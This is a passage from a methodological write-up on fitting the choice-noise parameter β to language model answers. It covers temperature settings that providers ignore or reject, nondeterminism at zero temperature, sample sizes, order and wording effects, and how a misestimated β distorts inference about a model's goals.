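With equal planets, the average β was between 4.998 and the upper limit of 5 for every model at every setting. This mainly shows that the limit was too low. The estimates can't show whether cooling from τ = 1 to τ = 0 increased β, because β was already so close to the limit. They also can't distinguish one run from another. The reliability of β was about zero, on a scale where 1 means that differences between runs are perfectly reliable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the limit.

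They interpret the high values as genuinely over-deterministic choice, but acknowledge that a misspecified fitted model could also produce them. Suppose a language model has settled on one planet and values it at 0.25, its true reward rate, while the planet it never visits stays at its initial value of 0. With β = 5, the language model should switch 22% of the time. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only about 3% of losses at τ = 0. To explain a 3% switching rate with that gap in value, β would have to be about 14. But the planets are equally good, so the language model gains nothing by staying. A tendency to repeat the last choice would produce the same behavior, and the fit can represent that tendency only as a high β.

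Gemini's β at τ = 2 also changed between tasks, from the ceiling when the planets were equal to about 0.93 when one was better. Both tasks used the same prompt format, decoding setting and one-letter answers. Part of the drop may come from invalid answers, about 2% of the total, which the experimenters counted as failures to find gold.

### Comparisons within one design

Estimates of β can still be compared if the analyst holds the task fixed. If the options, wording, utilities and token limit stay the same and only τ changes, dividing one estimate of β by the other cancels the unit of utility, along with any error that makes every utility gap too large by the same factor. Helzner claims only that the method supports comparisons within one design, not a ranking of models by how rational they are.

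The reply is right, but disagreement about the ranking of options doesn't cancel out. In the earlier example with 20% disagreement, β rose as τ fell, as it should, but by far too little. An analyst could conclude that lowering τ made the choices more consistent, but not by how much.

Comparing two models is riskier than comparing one model with itself, because the analyst's assumptions may be wrong in different ways for each model. In the bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini's β is twice Claude Haiku's, and the difference may come from GPT-4o-mini's honesty. Even when the design is fixed, a comparison made under one design may not hold under another. With the original wording, Claude Haiku bluffed more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini, but with the other two descriptions GPT-4o-mini bluffed slightly more often.

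Marketing researchers have a way to check whether a comparison of β makes sense. A fitted coefficient is a preference multiplied by a scale, so two groups with identical preferences can have different coefficients. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, therefore first test whether the two sets of coefficients are the same apart from a common factor. If they are, they then test whether that factor differs from one.

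Consider a model whose log-odds on three questions are 0.5, 1 and 2 at τ = 1. If they become 1, 2 and 4 at τ = 0.5, all three have doubled, so β has doubled. If they instead become 1, 0.5 and −1, the model's preferences between answers have changed, and no ratio of two β values describes the change.

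## Estimating choice noise from sampled answers

Comparing β at two temperatures makes sense only if the model ran at both, and users can no longer change the temperature of many commercial reasoning models. An analyst therefore has to check the temperature setting first, then estimate β from sampled answers without assuming that it equals 1/τ.

### Does the temperature setting work?

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers should remove the temperature setting from any request that uses reasoning. Two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, always reason, so developers can't set their temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave the setting out. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rejects any temperature other than the default, even with reasoning off.

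Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommended keeping the sampling temperature τ at 1 because lower values could cause loops or worse reasoning. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reports that two later models ignore the setting and that Google plans to reject it on future ones.

| Model | What happens to a temperature setting |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Works only with reasoning off |
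| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Some values cause an error |
| Claude Opus 5 | Any value except the default causes an error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No error and no effect |
| DeepSeek R1, through DeepSeek's own service | No error and no effect |

An analyst who requests an unsupported temperature may see no error if the request goes through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, sent GPT-5.5 a request with τ = 1.5 through the gateway OpenRouter. OpenAI rejects such requests when they arrive directly, but this one succeeded and the model answered normally. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns of the same behavior for Claude Sonnet 5. Other gateways are stricter. LiteLLM, according to its *Drop Unsupported Params*, raises an error by default and drops the setting only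 if the developer turns this on.

Someone who runs GPT-5.5 through OpenRouter at τ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 samples from the same distribution all three times, because the temperature setting is dropped. The fitted β will therefore be about the same each time, which could be mistaken for strong evidence against β = c/τ even though the runs don't test that relationship. A dropped setting may also explain other reports that temperature made no difference to a commercial reasoning model, such as the flat scores for Grok-4.1 with reasoning on.

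Immediate one-token answers offer a quick way to check that the temperature setting works. If a model splits its answers to a prompt about 60/40 at τ = 1, then under the softmax formula, lowering τ to 0.1 raises the odds of 1.5 to the tenth power. The favored answer should then appear about 49 times in 50 samples. If it appears about 30 times, the temperature setting isn't taking effect.

A temperature setting that passes this test with reasoning off may not work with reasoning on, as the OpenAI rules illustrate. A reasoning model's final answers may also be equally consistent at every temperature, so it is better to compare the full texts. If the setting works, repeated responses should share longer identical openings at a low temperature than at a high one.

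### Why outputs differ at τ = 0

The same prompt may produce different text even at τ = 0, where decoding is greedy and the output should always be the same. Akimitsu requested τ = 0 from 38 models and asked each question five times. In pilot runs, DeepSeek R1 changed its final answer on about one question in five. Temperature has no effect on R1, according to its documentation, so these changes probably came from ordinary sampling. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does apply the setting, also changed some of its answers.

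One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the server adds the terms of each logit. The difference matters only when two tokens are almost tied for the highest logit, but once a different token is chosen, everything after it can change.

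These near-ties are more likely to occur in long reasoning. If rounding changes one token in 10,000 on average, a 20-token answer has a 0.2% chance of containing a change, while 10,000 tokens of reasoning have a 63% chance.

Gateways are a second cause of variation. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the gateway by default picks one of several providers at random for each request, giving more weight to those with better price and performance. Providers may store the same open model's weights at different precision, which changes the logits, and may set different length limits. Akimitsu found one provider of R1 that stopped responses at about 4,000 tokens and another that allowed about 16,000, so the choice of provider could determine whether a hard question got an answer. An analyst can reduce this variation by naming one provider, turning off fallbacks and specifying the precision.

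τ does not control any of this. If a model picks the better of two options 95% of the time at τ = 0, its fitted β is finite even though 1/τ is infinite.

### How many samples are enough?

An analyst estimates the probability of a final answer from its share of repeated samples. (OpenAI does not provide token probabilities for reasoning requests.)

Suppose 40 samples all give the same answer. If the model has probability p of answering differently, the chance of seeing no other answer in 40 samples is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds 7.2%. A common shortcut approximates this bound as 3 divided by the number of samples, which gives 7.5%. With 95% confidence, the analyst can therefore conclude only that the model answers differently less than about 7.5% of the time. If there are two possible answers, the log-odds of the repeated answer exceed about 2.5, but the samples put no upper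 limit on them.

| Identical answers | Chance of the other answer could be as high as | Log-odds are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 26% | 1.05 |
| 40 | 7.2% | 2.55 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.81 |

Collecting ten times as many samples raises the lower limit by only about 2.3. With five repeats per question, as in Akimitsu's study, one can estimate average consistency over thousands of questions but learn very little about any one of them.

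Divided answers are more informative than unanimous ones. If the model gives one answer k times out of n, the standard error of the log-odds is about √(1/k + 1/(n − k)). With 24 answers out of 40, the log-odds are 0.41 and the 95% interval runs from −0.23 to 1.04, so the model may have no preference. With 240 out of 400, the interval narrows to between 0.21 and 0.61.

An analyst can use a small pilot to find questions with divided answers, but should then discard the pilot answers and sample again. Some questions will look evenly split in the pilot only by chance, and keeping those answers would bias the estimate of β towards zero.

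### Noise within a prompt and differences between prompts

Repeating one prompt shows how consistently the model answers it, but not whether the model would answer the same way if the question were reworded.

Akimitsu's main experiment measured accuracy and consistency on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each posed with and without an irrelevant passage and with and without a request for an explanation. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59% to 46%. Consistency, on a scale where 1 means that all five answers agree, hardly changed, going from 0.860 to 0.867 without the request for an explanation and from 0.878 to 0.869 with it. Measuring noise only by repeating prompts would therefore have shown almost no effect from the passage.

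The average combines two opposite effects. The passage lowered consistency by 0.015 in models that reason by default but raised it by about 0.017 in models with no reasoning mode, which repeated their wrong answers more often. Only five models had no reasoning mode, so the second figure may not hold for other such models.

To separate these sources of variation, an analyst can give each one its own term:

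log-odds of A over B = β × (U(A) − U(B)) + order + wording + task

The order term is positive if the prompt lists A first and equally negative if it lists B first. The wording and task terms account for anything else that pushes the model towards A or B. With many wordings and tasks, the analyst usually fits a multilevel model, which treats these terms as draws from a distribution and estimates its spread. If the data include several language models, each needs its own β and order term. The noise within a prompt is the probability that remains on the less likely answer after all these terms are included.

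The design has to allow each term to be estimated separately. If each task has only one utility gap, the task term can absorb the whole effect of utility. Each task therefore needs several gaps, for example the same gamble with different prizes. Each prompt should also appear with its options in both orders.

Suppose A is worth one more unit than B, β is 2 at τ = 1, and listing an option first adds 4 to its log-odds. The model answers immediately, so halving τ doubles all its log-odds.

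| τ | Picks A when A is first | Picks A when A is second | β if the analyst pools the answers | β with an order term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 11.9% | 0.23 | 2 |
| 0.5 | about 100% | 1.8% | 0.04 | 4 |

Pooling the answers makes β appear to fall when the temperature falls, although β has doubled. Including the order term recovers the right values in principle. In practice, the log-odds at τ = 0.5 with A first are 12, which means about one exception in 160,000 answers. The analyst would therefore need questions with weaker preferences.

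For a fixed budget, new prompts usually add more information than repeats. If two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then n repeats are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. With ρ = 0.5, ten repeats are equivalent to 1.8 independent answers. Some repeats are still necessary, because one answer per prompt isn't enough to separate noise within prompts from differences between them.

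Ignoring this correlation makes results look much too precise. When Akimitsu allowed for correlation within tasks and within models, the standard error for the effect of the irrelevant passage was 2.7 percentage points. Treating all 45,402 responses as independent would have given about 0.5 points. The responses provided only as much information about that effect as about 1,400 independent ones would have.

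### Testing and reporting the fit

An analyst should first simulate choosers with a known β on the planned questions and check whether the fit recovers it. When Helzner did this, the fit recovered β well but gave little information about beliefs and utilities separately. Adding gambles with stated probabilities, which should in principle reveal the utilities, narrowed the intervals for the utilities by less than 1%. The precision of the β estimate depended on the number of choices rather than their type. The companion report on Claude found large errors, so good recovery in one design doesn't guarantee it in another.

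The analyst should next use the fit to predict held-out choices and compare those predictions with a constant rate for each model, the baseline that beat the Boltzmann rule in the bluffing game. The held-out set should contain whole tasks, because if repeats of a prompt appear in both the fitted and held-out data, a fit with wording terms can predict the held-out choices from that prompt's usual answer, even if utility has no effect.

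Uncertainty estimates should use the same grouping. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate intervals by resampling clusters of related decisions. If the best estimate of β is zero, they report only an upper limit, because a prior that puts weight on values above zero would pull the estimate upwards.

A paper that reports β should also state the unit of utility, the temperature and the reasoning setting. Default reasoning settings can differ between models. Anthropic sets the default effort to high for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so identical requests that use the default make the two models reason at different levels. In Anthropic's tests, instructing Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from reasoning when effort was medium or above.

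A complete result might read: "β = 1.3 per dollar (95% interval 0.9 to 1.8), from 60 gambles in four wordings and both orders, with 10 samples of each prompt at τ = 1 and high reasoning effort; 2% of responses had no answer." It should also include the exact model version and the provider.

### What a wrong β does to goal inference

These precautions matter most when someone uses a model's choices to infer its goals. Suppose an observer considers two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, the model values option A one unit more than option B, and under the second, it values B one unit more than A. The observer sees that τ = 1 and sets β to 1.

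The model then picks A with a probability of 73% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, so each choice of A multiplies the odds in favor of the first by e, or about 2.7. If the model picks A all ten times it answers the same prompt, the observer calculates odds of e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1.

But the prompt may have always listed A first, and the model may pick whichever option comes first. The ten answers would then count as one observation, providing evidence of at most 2.7 to 1. If the order alone determined the answer, they provide no evidence.

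Even a small suspicion of this changes the result dramatically. Suppose that the observer allows a 1% chance that the order fixes the answer, and that it would then favor A or B with equal probability whatever the model's goal. The probability of ten choices of A is

- first hypothesis: 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.731¹⁰ = 0.0482
- second hypothesis: 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.269¹⁰ = 0.0050

The odds are now about 10 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. More repeats make things worse: after 100 identical answers, the odds are almost exactly 1 to 1. A chooser with β = 1 would almost never be that consistent, so an order effect becomes by far the better explanation. (A much larger β could also explain the consistency, but the observer ruled that out by setting β to 1/τ.)

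Swapping the options is an easy way to test whether their order determines the model's answer. If the model picks A five times in each order, the order isn't determining its answer, although the wording still might be. If it picks A five times in one order and B five times in the other, the choices cancel out and the odds return to 1 to 1, even for an observer who wrongly assumes β = 1.

Ten different prompts provide better evidence, but the conclusion still depends on β. If the model picks A every time and the answers are independent, the odds are e^(10β), which is about 22,000 to 1 for β = 1 but only 7 to 1 for β = 0.2.

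### What varying the temperature can still show

With an open-weight model, the analyst can run the software and be sure that the temperature setting works. Varying τ can then help identify the source of inconsistency. If a model prefers A under one wording and B under another, and both preferences grow stronger as τ falls, the disagreement comes from the prompts, not from sampling, and lowering τ further won't remove it.

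For immediate answers, the log-odds on each prompt should double when τ halves. If they don't, the sampler may be discarding unlikely tokens, or several different tokens may stand for the same answer.

A reasoning model has no such fixed target, but changes in its answers are still informative. If its favored answer changes as τ falls, several reasoning paths probably lead to different answers. A rise in missing answers suggests that the model is getting stuck in loops.

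When a provider doesn't allow changes in temperature, the analyst can still vary the wording, order and payoffs to test whether the model's choices follow utility at all. Reasoning effort is not a substitute for temperature, because it can change which answer the model prefers as well as how consistently it gives that answer. Power sampling is also hard to use as a replacement, because it needs far more access to the model than most providers give.
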